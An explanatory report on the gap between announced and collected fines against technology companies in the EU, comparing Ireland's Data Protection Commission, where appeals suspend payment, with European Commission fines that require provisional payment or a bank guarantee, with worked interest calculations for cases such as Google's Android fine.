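# The gap between fines announced and fines collected from technology companies

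## The steps between announcing a fine and collecting it

A fine on a technology company passes through several stages before a government can spend the money. A regulator investigates, decides and announces a sum. The company usually goes to court, and nobody knows how much it owes until the courts have finished. The amount collected can be far less than the amount announced. By September 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines under European privacy law, and companies had paid barely €20 million of it, according to The Irish Times article *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Two months earlier, Google had paid off a single European competition fine, over its Android phone software, with $5.2 billion in cash, according to the quarterly report of its parent company, Alphabet (2026).

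Neither figure is a good guide to European fines in general. Most of the Irish total is still before the courts, and Google paid eight years after the announcement.

### The laws and who imposes the fines

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data in the EU since May 2018. National data protection authorities impose the fines, and when a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its main European base takes the lead. For Google, Meta and TikTok, that country is Ireland. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm CMS counts GDPR fines across Europe, and its *Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026) put the total above €6 billion for the first time in March 2026. A month later, the *Fines* page of Ireland's Data Protection Commission showed €4.04 billion, which suggests that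 Ireland accounts for well over half of the total.

EU competition law forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition, and it forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. National authorities can also apply these rules, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, has brought the best-known cases against technology companies and imposes the fines in them. To calculate a fine, the Commission starts with up to 30% of the company's yearly sales of the product in question, then raises that amount according to how long the breach lasted. The fine may not exceed 10% of the whole group's turnover in the year before the decision.

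The Digital Markets Act (DMA) also concerns competition, but it sets duties in advance for a few "gatekeepers", large companies the Commission has designated for services such as search engines, browsers and marketplaces. Only the Commission imposes fines under the Act. In July 2026 it fined Google about $1 billion (€890 million) in two decisions, the largest total against one company under the Act, according to the South China Morning Post's *EU fines Google US$1 billion, risking US fury* (2026).

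The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online platforms moderate content, what they disclose, and what they do about illegal material. The Commission fines the very largest platforms and search engines, and national authorities deal with most of the others. The Commission's 2026 fines under the act include €550 million for the marketplace AliExpress and €200 million for its rival Temu. Gregersen's *Bliver EU's milliardbøder til techgiganterne nogensinde betalt?* (2026), an article for the Danish fact-checking outlet TjekDet on whether companies ever pay such fines, mentions both.

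### From the investigation to the public budget

The investigation alone can take years, during which the company owes no fine. The Irish regulator began looking into Google's use of location data in 2020 and announced a fine of €403 million on 21 September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026). Google's DMA case went faster. The Commission opened it in March 2024, sent Google preliminary findings a year later, and imposed the fines in July 2026 after receiving Google's response.

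The regulator then adopts a decision that sets out the breaches and the amount of the fine. That amount, before any appeal, is the *announced fine*, the number reported in headlines. It can be a total of smaller fines. The €403 million, for example, consists of eight separate fines, so a court could in principle strike out some and leave the rest.

The next step is the appeal. Every fine above €17 million on the Irish regulator's April 2026 list was under appeal. Google appealed against both DMA fines in October, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), and had taken the location fine to court by early November, according to *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data* (The Irish Times, 2026). Appeals against Irish fines go to the Irish courts, and the specific court depends on the size of the fine. Appeals against Commission fines go to the General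 Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, and from there to the Court of Justice on points of law.

An appeal affects the debt differently in the two systems. A *payable fine* is one that the company is legally obliged to pay now, and a *suspensive appeal* stops a fine from being payable until the court has ruled. Irish appeals are suspensive. Even without an appeal, the company owes nothing at first, because the regulator must ask a court to confirm the fine. Once the court has confirmed it, the regulator sends a payment notice, which gives the company 28 days to pay.

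An appeal against a Commission fine does not suspend the payment deadline in this way. The decision itself sets the deadline. A 2005 decision, quoted in a General Court judgment, gave the companies three months from notification to pay. After that, interest ran automatically at 5.56%, the European Central Bank's main rate plus 3.5 percentage points. The current version of the European Union's Financial Regulation, which governs the EU budget, includes the same 3.5-point premium.

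Under that regulation, a company that appeals can meet the deadline with either a *provisional payment*, which it gets back if it wins, or a *bank guarantee*, which is a bank's promise to pay the fine if the company loses. Google gave guarantees for the €3.0 billion fine that the Commission imposed in September 2025 over its advertising technology.

The Commission may invest a provisional payment in safe assets but may not spend it. If the courts cancel or reduce the fine, the Commission has 60 days to return the money, with interest at the central bank's rate plus 1.5 percentage points. The Commission had resisted paying such interest but lost in the Court of Justice in June 2024 (Agence Europe, *European Commission must pay interest on part of fine unduly imposed*).

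The final judgment settles what the company owes. EU judges can raise or lower a Commission competition fine. They can also annul, or cancel, all or part of the Commission's decision. In the Android case, the General Court reduced the fine from €4.3 billion to €4.1 billion in 2022, and the higher court dismissed Google's last appeal on 2 July 2026, as the Court of Justice of the European Union announced in *Google Android* (2026). The Commission can appeal an annulment. It did so after the General Court annulled a €1.5 billion fine over Google's AdSense business in September 2024, and the Court of Justice had still not ruled in the summer of 2026.

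Once no appeal is left, the money can go into a public budget. Commission fines go into the general EU budget and reduce member states' contributions the following year. Irish fines go to the Exchequer, the Irish government's central fund. A *collected fine* here means money that the public authority holds and that no court can order it to refund.

### What the measures count

Two ratios are useful for comparing regulators. The *collection share* is collected fines divided by announced fines, for a stated regulator, period and date. It measures how much of the announced money has been permanently collected. The *survival share* is the fraction of the announced amount that remains after all appeals have ended, counting only closed cases. It measures how well the regulator's decisions have held up in court.

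Suppose that a regulator has announced four fines of €100 million each, and that they have reached different stages.

| State of the fine | Cash held (€m) | Collected (€m) | Case closed? | Amount surviving (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company has paid, no appeal left | 100 | 100 | Yes | 100 |
| Company has paid provisionally, appeal pending | 100 | 0 | No | Not yet known |
| Appeal suspends payment | 0 | 0 | No | Not yet known |
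| Court annulled the fine before any payment | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| **Total** | **200** | **100** | **2 of 4** | **100 of 200** |

Announced fines come to €400 million. The authority has €200 million in its accounts but may have to return half of that, so collected fines are €100 million and the collection share is 25%. The survival share leaves out the two open cases. Of the €200 million in fines in closed cases, €100 million still stands, so the survival share is 50%. Cash held is also 50% of announced fines, but that is a coincidence. If the company that paid provisionally had used a bank guarantee instead, cash held would drop to €100 million and neither share would change.

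Of the other €300 million, the authority holds €100 million while it waits for a judgment, a company holds €100 million while it waits too, and €100 million turned out not to be owed. Nobody in the example is late with a payment. In practice, some fines may also be final, due and still unpaid, and these are the ones that companies have escaped in the ordinary sense. The collection share does not separate them from other uncollected fines.

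The two shares also move as cases close. If both pending appeals fail and the companies pay, collected fines rise to €300 million and both shares end at 75%. If both appeals succeed, both shares end at 25%. Once every case has closed, a simple relation holds:

collection share = survival share × fraction of the surviving fines that companies have paid

Until the court cases end, the share of fines collected can be low simply because the courts are slow. Calculations of that share should exclude interest, which can make a regulator appear to have collected more than it announced. Google's $5.2 billion figure for the Android fine, for example, included interest.

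### Why a low share does not mean that companies have escaped

If the regulator in the example announces a fifth fine of €100 million, its collection share drops from 25% to 20%, although no company has done anything differently. Every new fine lowers the share at first, because it counts in full as announced immediately but as collected only years later.

Delay greatly reduces the share of fines collected, even when every company pays in full. If a regulator announces €100 million of fines each year and each fine takes five years to close, after six years it has announced €600 million and collected €100 million, or 17%. The share rises to 50% after ten years and 75% after twenty, but never reaches 100% while the regulator keeps issuing fines. If the fines grow from year to year, as they often have for technology companies, the share is even lower.

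The share of Irish fines collected has fallen because new fines have raised the total while the amount paid has hardly changed. Companies had paid €19.9 million of €3.26 billion, or 0.6%, by the end of October 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Data watchdog collects only €19.9m out of €3.26bn in fines* (2024). By January 2026, the announced total was €4.04 billion and the share paid was about 0.5%, based on figures in The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). By September, the share was about 0.4%.

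The age of the fines also affects the share collected. The oldest large Irish fine still under appeal, €225 million against WhatsApp, dates from August 2021, and the biggest, €1.2 billion against Meta, from May 2023. Google took seven years to pay the Commission's 2017 fine over its shopping search service, which it paid in 2024, as Alphabet's *Commitments and Contingencies* records. The Android fine took a year longer. On the same timetable, WhatsApp would pay in 2028 or 2029, and Meta in 2030 or 2031. The 0.4% collection share in 2026 is therefore a very poor guide to how much these companies will eventually pay.

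Direct evidence on Commission fines is limited. When Gregersen asked about four of them in November 2026, the Commission said that companies had paid two and that the courts had not yet upheld the other two, so none was both final and unpaid. Four cases chosen by a journalist cannot show how common such fines are, but they are consistent with the view that most of the uncollected money is from fines still before the courts.

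The delay may still weaken Irish fines as a deterrent, because a company that appeals against one keeps the use of the money and puts up nothing in the meantime. A company that appeals against a Commission fine has to provide cash or a guarantee. Telling slow collection from failed collection requires grouping fines by the year they were announced and comparing them at the same age, such as Irish fines from 2021 with Commission fines five years after their announcement.

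## Irish data protection fines: nothing is due until a court confirms it

Ireland has so many unpaid fines partly because Google, Meta, TikTok and LinkedIn are all based there. Their presence has made Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) the main enforcer of EU privacy law against large technology companies, according to The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban*. Critics have long considered the DPC too lenient with these companies.

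Complaints from other countries therefore end up in Dublin. In 2018 the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net complained to the French authority about LinkedIn's targeted advertising, on behalf of 8,540 users. The French authority passed the complaint to the DPC, which investigated for six years and fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024, according to Irish Legal News' *Court determines preliminary issues in LinkedIn appeal of 2024 DPC decision*.

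In such cases, the DPC must send a draft decision to the other national authorities concerned. If they object and cannot reach agreement with the DPC, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute with a decision that binds the DPC. A company can then challenge both the DPC's decision and the Board's, which is how the WhatsApp case delayed many others.

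### From the decision to a debt

Under section 142 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, a company has 28 days from receiving notice of a fine to appeal, according to the current text in Revised Acts, an official collection of updated Irish statutes. The Circuit Court hears appeals against fines of up to €75,000 and the High Court hears the rest, so every appeal in a large technology case goes to the High Court.

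The judge can consider any evidence or argument, even if the company never put it to the DPC. The court can then do one of three things:

- confirm the decision
- replace it with whatever decision the court considers "just and appropriate", including a different fine or no fine
- annul it

In each case the court must follow Article 83 of the GDPR, which lists the factors that determine a fine and sets the maximum. Section 142 does not limit a "different fine" to a lower one, so in theory a company that appeals could owe more.

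The Act does not say how closely a judge should examine the DPC's reasoning. In LinkedIn's appeal, the DPC argued that the High Court should intervene only if it found a "serious and significant error". Ms Justice Nessa Cahill rejected that standard on 20 April 2026. *DPC Enforcement Update* (O'Donnell and Corbett, 2026) explains that, under her ruling, a judge may give weight to the DPC's views on matters within its expertise but must not presume that its decision is correct. Cahill also held that section 142 covers only the fine. A company that disputes the breach itself has to use section 150, but it can also challenge the fine under that section in the same case.

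Full review lets companies win on more grounds, but it also gives judges more material to read. Establishing what kind of appeal LinkedIn was entitled to took 18 months from the date of the fine, and the appeal itself had still not been heard.

If a company does not appeal, section 143 of the Act requires the DPC to ask the Circuit Court to confirm the fine "as soon as is practicable" after the 28 days are up. The court must confirm it unless it "sees good reason not to do so". The rule was already in the government's 2017 outline of the bill. In *Breaking down the General Scheme of Data Protection Bill 2017*, the law firm William Fry pointed out that the text gave no indication of how good the reason had to be. The firm found similar wording in the 2007 law on disciplining doctors.

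In practice, court confirmation has been a slow formality. On 29 November 2022 the Dublin Circuit Court confirmed six fines, which the Data Protection Commission (2022) listed the next day. The smallest, €1,500 against MOVE Ireland, dated from August 2021, 15 months earlier. The largest, €17 million against Meta, dated from March 2022, eight months earlier. None of the six organisations had challenged its fine, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data watchdog to collect nearly €18m in GDPR-related fines*.

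### How much companies have paid

*Billions in data protection fines imposed, just €20 million collected*, published by thestory.ie, sets out yearly figures that the DPC released in January 2026 under freedom-of-information law.

| Year | Fines imposed (€m) | Paid (€m) | Collection share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.785 | 0.075 | 9.6% |
| 2021 | 225 | 0.8 | 0.36% |
| 2022 | about 1,080 | 17.6 | 1.6% |
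| 2023 | 1,550 | 0.815 | 0.05% |
| 2024 | 652 | 0.583 | 0.09% |
| 2025 | 531 | 0.125 | 0.02% |
| **Total** | **about 4,040** | **20.0** | **0.5%** |

The release put the fines for 2022 at "just over €1 billion", and the figure of €1.08 billion comes from subtracting the other years from the total. The release rounded the amount paid to €17 million. An earlier release, which Echo Live's *Small fraction of €3.26 billion fines levied by Data Commissioner* reported in December 2024, gave €17.6 million, and with that figure the payments add up to €20 million.

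Nearly all of the 2022 money must be Meta's €17 million fine. The six fines the court confirmed that November total €17.64 million, which matches the amount paid, and every larger fine on the DPC's list was still under appeal in April 2026. Meta's fine, which it did not challenge, therefore accounts for about 85% of everything the DPC has ever collected. Most of the other organisations in that batch were Irish institutions such as Bank of Ireland, Limerick's council and the Teaching Council.

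The match also suggests that the DPC recorded payments by the year it collected them, and that press reports are wrong to treat each payment as coming out of that year's fines. The reports say, for example, that €17 million of the 2022 fines has been paid, but three of the six fines in the €17.64 million were from 2021. The release also shows only €75,000 paid for 2020, although the DPC fined Twitter €450,000 that December and the Circuit Court later confirmed the fine, according to Digital Watch's *Irish DPC confirms €450,000 fine against Twitter*. If so, the yearly shares compare one year's receipts with the same year's announcements and cannot show how much of the 2021 fines, say, companies have paid, though the total of 0.5% is unaffected.

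A single large fine can also make up most of a year's total. The DPC's fines for 2025 came to €530,773,000, according to William Fry's *A record breaking year*, of which €530 million was TikTok's and the remaining €773,000 was everyone else's.

The DPC told thestory.ie that it considered none of its fines uncollectable. It had given much the same answer in late 2024, when a journalist asked whether it had written any off. This is believable in that Meta, Google and TikTok can all afford to pay and have large operations in Ireland. But the DPC was talking about enforcing fines after the courts have confirmed them, and its answer is little help in predicting how many they will confirm.

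### WhatsApp's fine and the cases behind it

The DPC also said that many of the unpaid fines depended on the WhatsApp case, which began with complaints about the messaging service soon after the GDPR took effect. In December 2018 the DPC opened an investigation into whether WhatsApp, which Meta owns, told people clearly enough what it did with their data. It sent a draft decision to the other authorities in December 2020. They disagreed with parts of it, and the dispute went to the European Data Protection Board, which found further breaches and told the DPC to change the penalties, including the size of the fines. The DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million in August 2021.

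WhatsApp asked the EU's General Court to annul the board's decision. In December 2022 the court refused to hear the case, reasoning that the board's decision was only an intermediate step and that WhatsApp should challenge the DPC's final decision in an Irish court. WhatsApp appealed, and on 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that WhatsApp could challenge the board's decision directly, because it bound the DPC and left it no discretion over the result (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P*, 2026). The case went back to the General Court, which now has to decide whether WhatsApp broke the law.

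For four and a half years after the fine, the EU courts considered only whether WhatsApp could bring its case. The General Court still has to rule on the substance, and the losing side can then appeal again. WhatsApp's Irish appeal, not the EU case, suspends the fine. An Irish judge has good reason to wait for the EU ruling, because national courts cannot declare an EU body's decision invalid.

The DPC did not say which other fines depended on the case, but they are most likely those in which the board also issued a binding decision. Such fines include Meta's €1.2 billion fine from 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and TikTok's €345 million fine from the same year over children's accounts. Both were still under appeal in April 2026, and the total paid had not changed by September. The February ruling probably delayed payment of such fines further, because companies can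 challenge the same fine in a second court. If WhatsApp had lost, only the Irish proceedings would have remained.

### TikTok, Meta, LinkedIn and Google

Other appeals have gone ahead without waiting for the WhatsApp case. The seven fines below total €3.1 billion, more than two-thirds of the value of all fines the DPC has imposed.

| Company and subject | Fine (€m) | Imposed | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
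| WhatsApp, transparency | 225 | August 2021 | EU General Court to rule on the substance |
| Meta, transfers to the US | 1,200 | May 2023 | Under appeal in April 2026 |
| TikTok, children's accounts | 345 | September 2023 | Under appeal in April 2026 |
| Meta, passwords | 91 | September 2024 | Under appeal in April 2026 |
| LinkedIn, targeted advertising | 310 | October 2024 | Type of appeal settled in April 2026, fine undecided |
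| TikTok, transfers to China | 530 | May 2025 | Breaches upheld in June 2026, questions on the fine sent to the Court of Justice in July |
| Google, location data | 403 | September 2026 | Court challenge under way by November 2026 |

TikTok's case over transfers to China has moved fastest. The DPC opened its inquiry in September 2021, after learning from TikTok that staff in China could access European users' data remotely. In May 2025 it imposed two fines, of €485 million and €45 million. It also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers unless they complied with the GDPR within six months. TikTok appealed 25 days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *High Court granted TikTok leave to challenge EUR 530 million GDPR fine*.

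The appeal suspended the fine automatically, but TikTok had to ask a judge to suspend the transfer order, as Irish Legal News' *Stay on DPC decision granted to TikTok* explains. The High Court did so in November 2025. It considered the risk to users limited and temporary, and the damage to TikTok from a halt nearly impossible to quantify. The DPC appealed, and the Supreme Court sided with TikTok on 30 April 2026, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. A company can suspend a fine just by filing an appeal on time, but the law firm Matheson's *Raising the bar* says that it now has to show it has a "strong case" to get this kind of order suspended.

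In June 2026 the High Court rejected most of TikTok's arguments on the transfers themselves. It upheld the DPC's findings that TikTok had not shown that the data was properly protected in China and that its 2021 privacy policy should have named China as a destination. But the court also found that the DPC had wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law that TikTok had submitted, and had wrongly dismissed TikTok's new security measures without explaining why. These errors did not affect the findings of a breach, but they might have affected the remedy. The court therefore cancelled the corrective orders and told the DPC to reconsider, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The TikTok decision* (2026). By the end of the month the DPC was reconsidering the transfer ban.

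The High Court has yet to decide on the amount of the €530 million fine, although some reports took its June ruling to mean that it had upheld the fine. Mr Justice Mulcahy gave a separate judgment on the fines on 30 June, and a month later the court referred four questions about Article 83 to the Court of Justice. *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court* (Newman, 2026) reported that the Irish court will decide on the fine once it has the answers. Such referrals usually take more than a year. Because Article 83 governs every GDPR fine, the answers could also change the size of others.

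Meta has several cases running at once. Its appeal against the €91 million fine over passwords raises some of the same legal questions as LinkedIn's appeal. According to a commentary on the legal research site Casemine, the High Court has had to consider whether a company has a right to be heard when a judge decides those questions in someone else's case. Meta has also gone to court before being fined. After a complaint from one person, the DPC drafted a decision in October 2025 that could lead to a fine of up to €430 million. Meta asked the High Court to intervene, but the court rejected all of its arguments on 21 May 2026 (*Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine*, The Irish Times, 2026).

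Some companies are challenging the law as well as their fines. In its challenge to its 2023 fine, TikTok disputes whether the 2018 Act is constitutional, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok challenges €345m DPC fine for violations of child privacy rules* (2023), and LinkedIn has also challenged parts of the Act. If a court struck down the DPC's power to fine, all the unpaid fines could be in doubt, so the share of Irish fines collected is more likely to change in a few large jumps than to rise steadily.

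Google's case over location data has only just reached the courts. It goes back to complaints made in 2018, according to The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). The DPC found that Google had processed the data unlawfully and unfairly through three of its features, and that users may not have known Google was using it to target them with advertising. The breaches ran from May 2018 to February 2020, as The New Indian Express' *EU fines Google 403 million euros for location data breach* (2026) reported, and Google has since changed several of the practices. The fine came more than six and a half years after the breaches ended.

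### Interest during an appeal

Interest very probably does not run on an Irish fine while an appeal is pending. Sections 142 and 143 do not provide for it, and until a court confirms the fine there is no debt on which to charge it. A company that loses its appeal would then pay the same amount as if it had paid on the first day, in euros that inflation had made less valuable. If money earns 3% a year, each year of delay on the €1.2 billion fine would be worth €36 million to Meta, and its legal fees would have to be very high to cancel that out.

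### Should an appeal suspend the fine?

The main argument for suspending a fine during an appeal is that the fine may be wrong. The DPC investigates a company, decides whether it broke the law and sets the penalty before any judge looks at the case. TikTok argues that a penalty of €530 million is so severe that the law should treat it as criminal, with the protections a criminal defendant has. It relies on the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok given High Court permission to challenge €530m fine* (2025). The June ruling gives some support to the broader concern that fines may be wrong, since the judge found that the DPC had ignored relevant evidence. Paying first could also do lasting harm to a small company or a charity, even if it won its money back years later.

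The argument against automatic suspension is that it rewards companies for appealing even when they expect to lose. An appeal costs only legal fees, and the company probably pays no interest on the unpaid fine. Meta accepted a fine of €17 million but appealed against the much larger ones, as a company trying to delay payment would. This is weak evidence, because Meta may also have had better arguments in the larger cases.

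The High Court's reasoning about TikTok's data transfers also counts against automatically suspending fines during an appeal. The court suspended the transfer order largely because nobody could have calculated how much halting the transfers would cost TikTok. The amount of a fine is known exactly, and if a company pays and then wins, the state can return the money with interest, leaving the company roughly where it started. A fine is therefore one of the easier penalties to enforce before an appeal is over.

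Due process requires that a court be able to review the fine, but there seems to be less reason for the company to keep the money until then. Ireland could keep the full appeal and require a deposit or a bank guarantee, as the European Commission does. Or it could make companies ask a judge to suspend payment and show a strong case, as they already must for other orders. Either change could exempt organisations that cannot afford to pay up front.

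Neither change would necessarily make the cases much shorter. Google's appeals against two Commission fines lasted seven and eight years without any such suspension. A deposit would mostly change who bears the cost of the delay, but it would still matter for deterrence because companies would have less to gain from a weak appeal.

It also would not shorten the years before a fine. In *Nur 400 Millionen Strafe für Googles jahrelangen Rechtsbruch* (2026), a report on the Google decision for the German news site netzpolitik.org, Rudl describes the drawn-out procedure as further proof of Ireland's enforcement problem. The record supports this criticism of the DPC's own pace. The DPC took about six years to decide on Google and six on LinkedIn, longer than any of its large fines has so far spent in court. Even if Google had had to pay on the day the fine was announced, it would have been paying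 for something it had stopped doing in early 2020.

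## European Commission fines: payment or a bank guarantee comes before the appeal

Five years after the European Commission fined Google over its shopping search service, it had collected none of the money. The same was true of its Android fine against Google after five years, and of Ireland's similarly large and contested fine against WhatsApp after the same time. But Google had to provide bank guarantees that would cover its fines if it lost, whereas WhatsApp has put up nothing. Google has since paid both fines, each within months of losing its last appeal.

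### The three-month deadline

A company has two months from notification to challenge a fine in court and three months to pay it, according to the European Commission's annual accounts for 2025 (European Commission, 2026). Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, an appeal does not suspend the payment deadline. EU judges can order a suspension in a particular case, but the company has to request and justify it, much as TikTok had to in Ireland for its data transfers.

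Under Article 108 of the European Union's Financial Regulation, the Commission's accounting officer chooses the account for a provisional payment and decides whether to accept a bank guarantee. The guarantee has to be "enforceable on demand" and independent of the company's own obligation to pay, so once the last appeal has failed, the bank must pay when the Commission asks, even if the company has gone bankrupt. The article covers fines from any EU institution, so competition, DMA and DSA fines follow the same procedure, as will the Commission's fines under the EU AI Act.

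A company that neither pays nor provides a bank guarantee owes default interest at 3.5 percentage points above the European Central Bank's main rate, and the Commission can start recovering the money. The Commission's decision is enforceable without the court confirmation that Ireland's regulator needs for its fines. The Commission can also deduct the fine from anything the EU owes the company.

The rules make some allowance for companies that cannot pay. The accounting officer may grant extra time, with interest and normally with a guarantee. The officer may waive the guarantee if a company is willing to pay but is in financial distress and cannot get one. The Commission can give up on a debt only on limited grounds, such as when the company is insolvent, recovery would cost more than the debt, or the harm would be disproportionate. These provisions partly address the concern that having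 to pay before the appeal would ruin small organisations, although a company still has to persuade an official that it qualifies.

### Cash or a guarantee

Three interest rules determine what each choice costs:

- A company that gives a guarantee and loses owes the fine plus interest at the central bank's rate plus 1.5 points, counted from the payment deadline.
- A company that pays provisionally and loses owes nothing more, and the Commission keeps whatever the money has earned.
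- A company that pays provisionally and wins gets its money back with interest, also at the central bank's rate plus 1.5 points.

In all three cases, the central bank rate used is the one in force at the start of the month in which the Commission adopted its decision. It stays the same however long the case lasts.

For a fine of €100 million, a central bank rate of 2% and a five-year appeal, the company would make the following payments, assuming simple interest.

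| Company's choice | If it loses | If it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional payment | Pays €100m at the start | Pays €100m at the start, gets back €117.5m at the end |
| Bank guarantee | Pays €117.5m at the end, plus the bank's fees | Pays only the bank's fees |
| Neither | Pays €127.5m at the end, unless the Commission recovers the money sooner | Pays nothing |

A company that pays in cash has €100 million less at the start, and €117.5 million more at the end, than one that gives a guarantee. This is true whether it wins or loses, so its confidence in its case should not affect the choice. A provisional payment is in effect a loan to the Commission, here at 3.5% a year. A guarantee is the better choice only if the money is worth more to the company than that rate plus the bank's fees.

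The Commission does not hold most of the money in dispute, which suggests that large companies usually prefer to provide a bank guarantee. The totals in the Commission's accounts cover all the companies it has fined, not only technology companies.

| Fines not yet finally collected (€m) | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 12,247 | 15,604 |
| Provisionally paid | 2,161 | 2,823 |
| Not paid | 10,086 | 12,781 |
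| Part of the unpaid amount written down | 934 | 1,817 |
| Unpaid amount after write-downs | 9,152 | 10,964 |

At the end of 2025, companies had provisionally paid 18% of the total. The table does not list guarantees separately, but they covered at most the €12.8 billion that companies had not paid. That amount also includes fines that were not yet due, such as X's December 2025 fine, and fines on companies that had provided neither cash nor a guarantee. Guarantees probably account for most of it. Google's Android and advertising technology fines alone came to €7.1 billion, more than half of the unpaid amount.

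The write-downs roughly indicate how much the Commission doubts it will collect. It writes down a fine if the company has provided no security and may be insolvent. It apparently also does so if the company has given a guarantee but the Commission thinks it will probably lose in court. The €1.8 billion was 12% of all outstanding fines.

Since 2010 the Commission has put provisional payments into a fund called BUFI. At the end of 2025 the fund's investments were worth €2.7 billion, and another €237 million from fines was in bank accounts. The Commission also listed €2.3 billion of fines as a contingent liability, which is money it may have to give back.

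The EU reports two figures for its income from fines. The Commission's accounts show €5.4 billion in revenue from fines for 2025, but the Commission books a fine as revenue as soon as it has notified the company, so this is closer to an announced total than to a collected one. The budget counts only final fines, and its heading for fines, default interest and other financial revenue brought in €2.6 billion in 2025. Competition fines made up most of that, according to the European Commission's *Consolidated annual accounts of the European Union for the financial year 2025* (2026). The original budget had allowed for €182 million under that heading. The timing of final judgments is hard to predict, so much of this income is unplanned.

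### The Android fine from 2018 to 2026

The Commission fined Google €4,342,865,000 on 18 July 2018. In 2022, the General Court annulled the part of the decision on revenue-sharing agreements with phone makers and network operators, and therefore reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Google paid in July 2026, the month the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed its last appeal.

The best evidence of the payment is Alphabet's own quarterly report, which gives a figure of $5.2 billion in cash. The Next Web's *Google’s record EU fine won’t just punish Google*, which relies on reporting by Politico, puts the payment at €4.6 billion including interest. The two figures agree at the exchange rate used in DW's *Google must pay record €4.1 billion fine, top EU court rules* (2026), which converted €4.125 billion into $4.67 billion on the day of the judgment.

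Google must have covered the fine with a guarantee until then. If it had paid provisionally in 2018, it would have had nothing left to pay in 2026 and would have owed no interest. Companies already had both options in 2018. An earlier version of Article 108, *Recovery of fines, other penalties or sanctions imposed by Union institutions*, includes them and is part of a regulation dated the same day as the Android decision.

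The interest fits the rule for guarantees:

1. The central bank's main rate was zero in July 2018, so the annual rate was 1.5%.
2. Interest ran from the payment deadline, around the middle of October 2018, until July 2026, which is about 7.75 years.
3. At 1.5% a year, that comes to 11.6% of €4.125 billion, or €480 million.
4. The fine and the interest together come to €4.605 billion.

Interest on the original €4.343 billion would have brought the total for the reduced fine to about €4.63 billion, which also rounds to €4.6 billion, but charging it would make little sense because the General Court had cancelled part of that debt. The default rate of 3.5% would have brought the total to €5.2 billion, which is far too high. Annual compounding at 1.5% also gives €4.63 billion, so the rounded total is consistent with either simple or compound interest. Over the full eight years from the announcement,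 the total implies interest of about 1.4% a year, slightly below the actual rate because no interest ran in the first three months.

The 1.5% interest rate on Google's fine was not obviously cheap in 2018. Alphabet had borrowed for ten years at about 2% in 2016, but that was in dollars, and interest rates were lower in euros. Google benefited later, when the European Central Bank raised its main rate to as high as 4.5% in 2023 while the rate on the fine stayed at 1.5%. Even the EU, a very safe borrower, paid €14.0 billion in interest in 2025 on average borrowings of about €663 billion, which works out at 2.1%.

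If money earns 3% a year, the rate used earlier for Meta's Irish fine, Google could have earned €124 million a year on the €4.125 billion and would have owed €62 million a year in interest. Delaying payment would therefore have gained Google €62 million a year, minus bank fees and legal costs. The interest due under the Commission's rule would have offset about half of the gain from waiting. In Ireland, where interest very probably does not run during an appeal, the company keeps the whole gain.

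Delay is more expensive for newer fines. The central bank's rate was 2.15% in September 2025, when the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over advertising technology, so the guarantee rate on that fine is 3.65%. The interest is about €108 million a year. A company that earns 3% on its money would lose money by delaying payment. The incentive to prolong a case therefore depends heavily on interest rates in the month of the decision, which are unrelated to the breach.

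After the final judgment, the Commission must enter the money in the EU budget as soon as possible, though it may wait until the following year if the judgment comes after 1 September. The Android ruling came two months before that date, and the Commission planned to add the €4.6 billion to the 2026 budget through an amendment. The Next Web reported that the payment was worth more than 2% of that budget. Germany, which provides about a quarter of the EU's funding, could save roughly €1 billion in contributions.

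### What the Commission owes when it loses

The Financial Regulation provides interest on a refunded payment but no compensation for bank guarantee fees, so a company that gave a guarantee and won its appeal still bears a small cost.

In January 2021, the Commission lost a Court of Justice case over interest on a repaid fine to Printeos, a Spanish envelope maker whose fine the General Court had annulled. The Commission lost a second case over such interest in June 2024, against Deutsche Telekom. It had returned about €12 million of that company's fine without interest, and the courts ordered it to add about €1.8 million.

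*Judgment of the General Court (Third Chamber)* (2026) summarises the rule from these cases. When a court annuls a decision, the treaty requires the institution to undo its effects, which includes paying interest on the money it held, from the day of payment to the day of the refund. The Commission has no discretion over whether to pay this interest, and the company does not have to prove a loss. The 2026 case was about farm subsidies. The Czech Republic wanted interest on €151,117 that the Commission had wrongly withheld, and the court distinguished this from the earlier cases, in which a person had paid a fine, tax or similar charge.

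The interest on a large fine can be substantial. Intel provisionally paid a €1.06 billion competition fine in 2009, and the General Court annulled it in January 2022. Intel then went back to court to claim €593 million in interest, more than half the fine.

Deutsche Telekom received interest at 3.5 percentage points above the central bank's rate, but the current regulation, adopted three months after the judgment in its case, sets the premium at 1.5 points. If Google had paid the original Android fine in cash in October 2018 and won outright in July 2026, the Commission would have owed it about €500 million in interest at the lower premium and €1.2 billion at the higher one. Any interest not covered by the BUFI fund's earnings would have had to come from elsewhere in the EU's finances.

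The EU institutions have not settled how to pay for this interest in the long run. A joint statement on the new regulation, published by the European Parliament (2024), refers to a lasting solution for the period after 2027, including the rate that companies should receive.

A reasonable argument for the lower premium is that it matches what a company with a guarantee pays if it loses, so neither side profits from the other's mistake. The argument for the higher premium is that a company that has to pay in cash may have to borrow at a much higher rate than the central bank's. This second argument is weaker for a company that could have given a guarantee instead, as Google did, than for a small company that no bank would guarantee on affordable terms.

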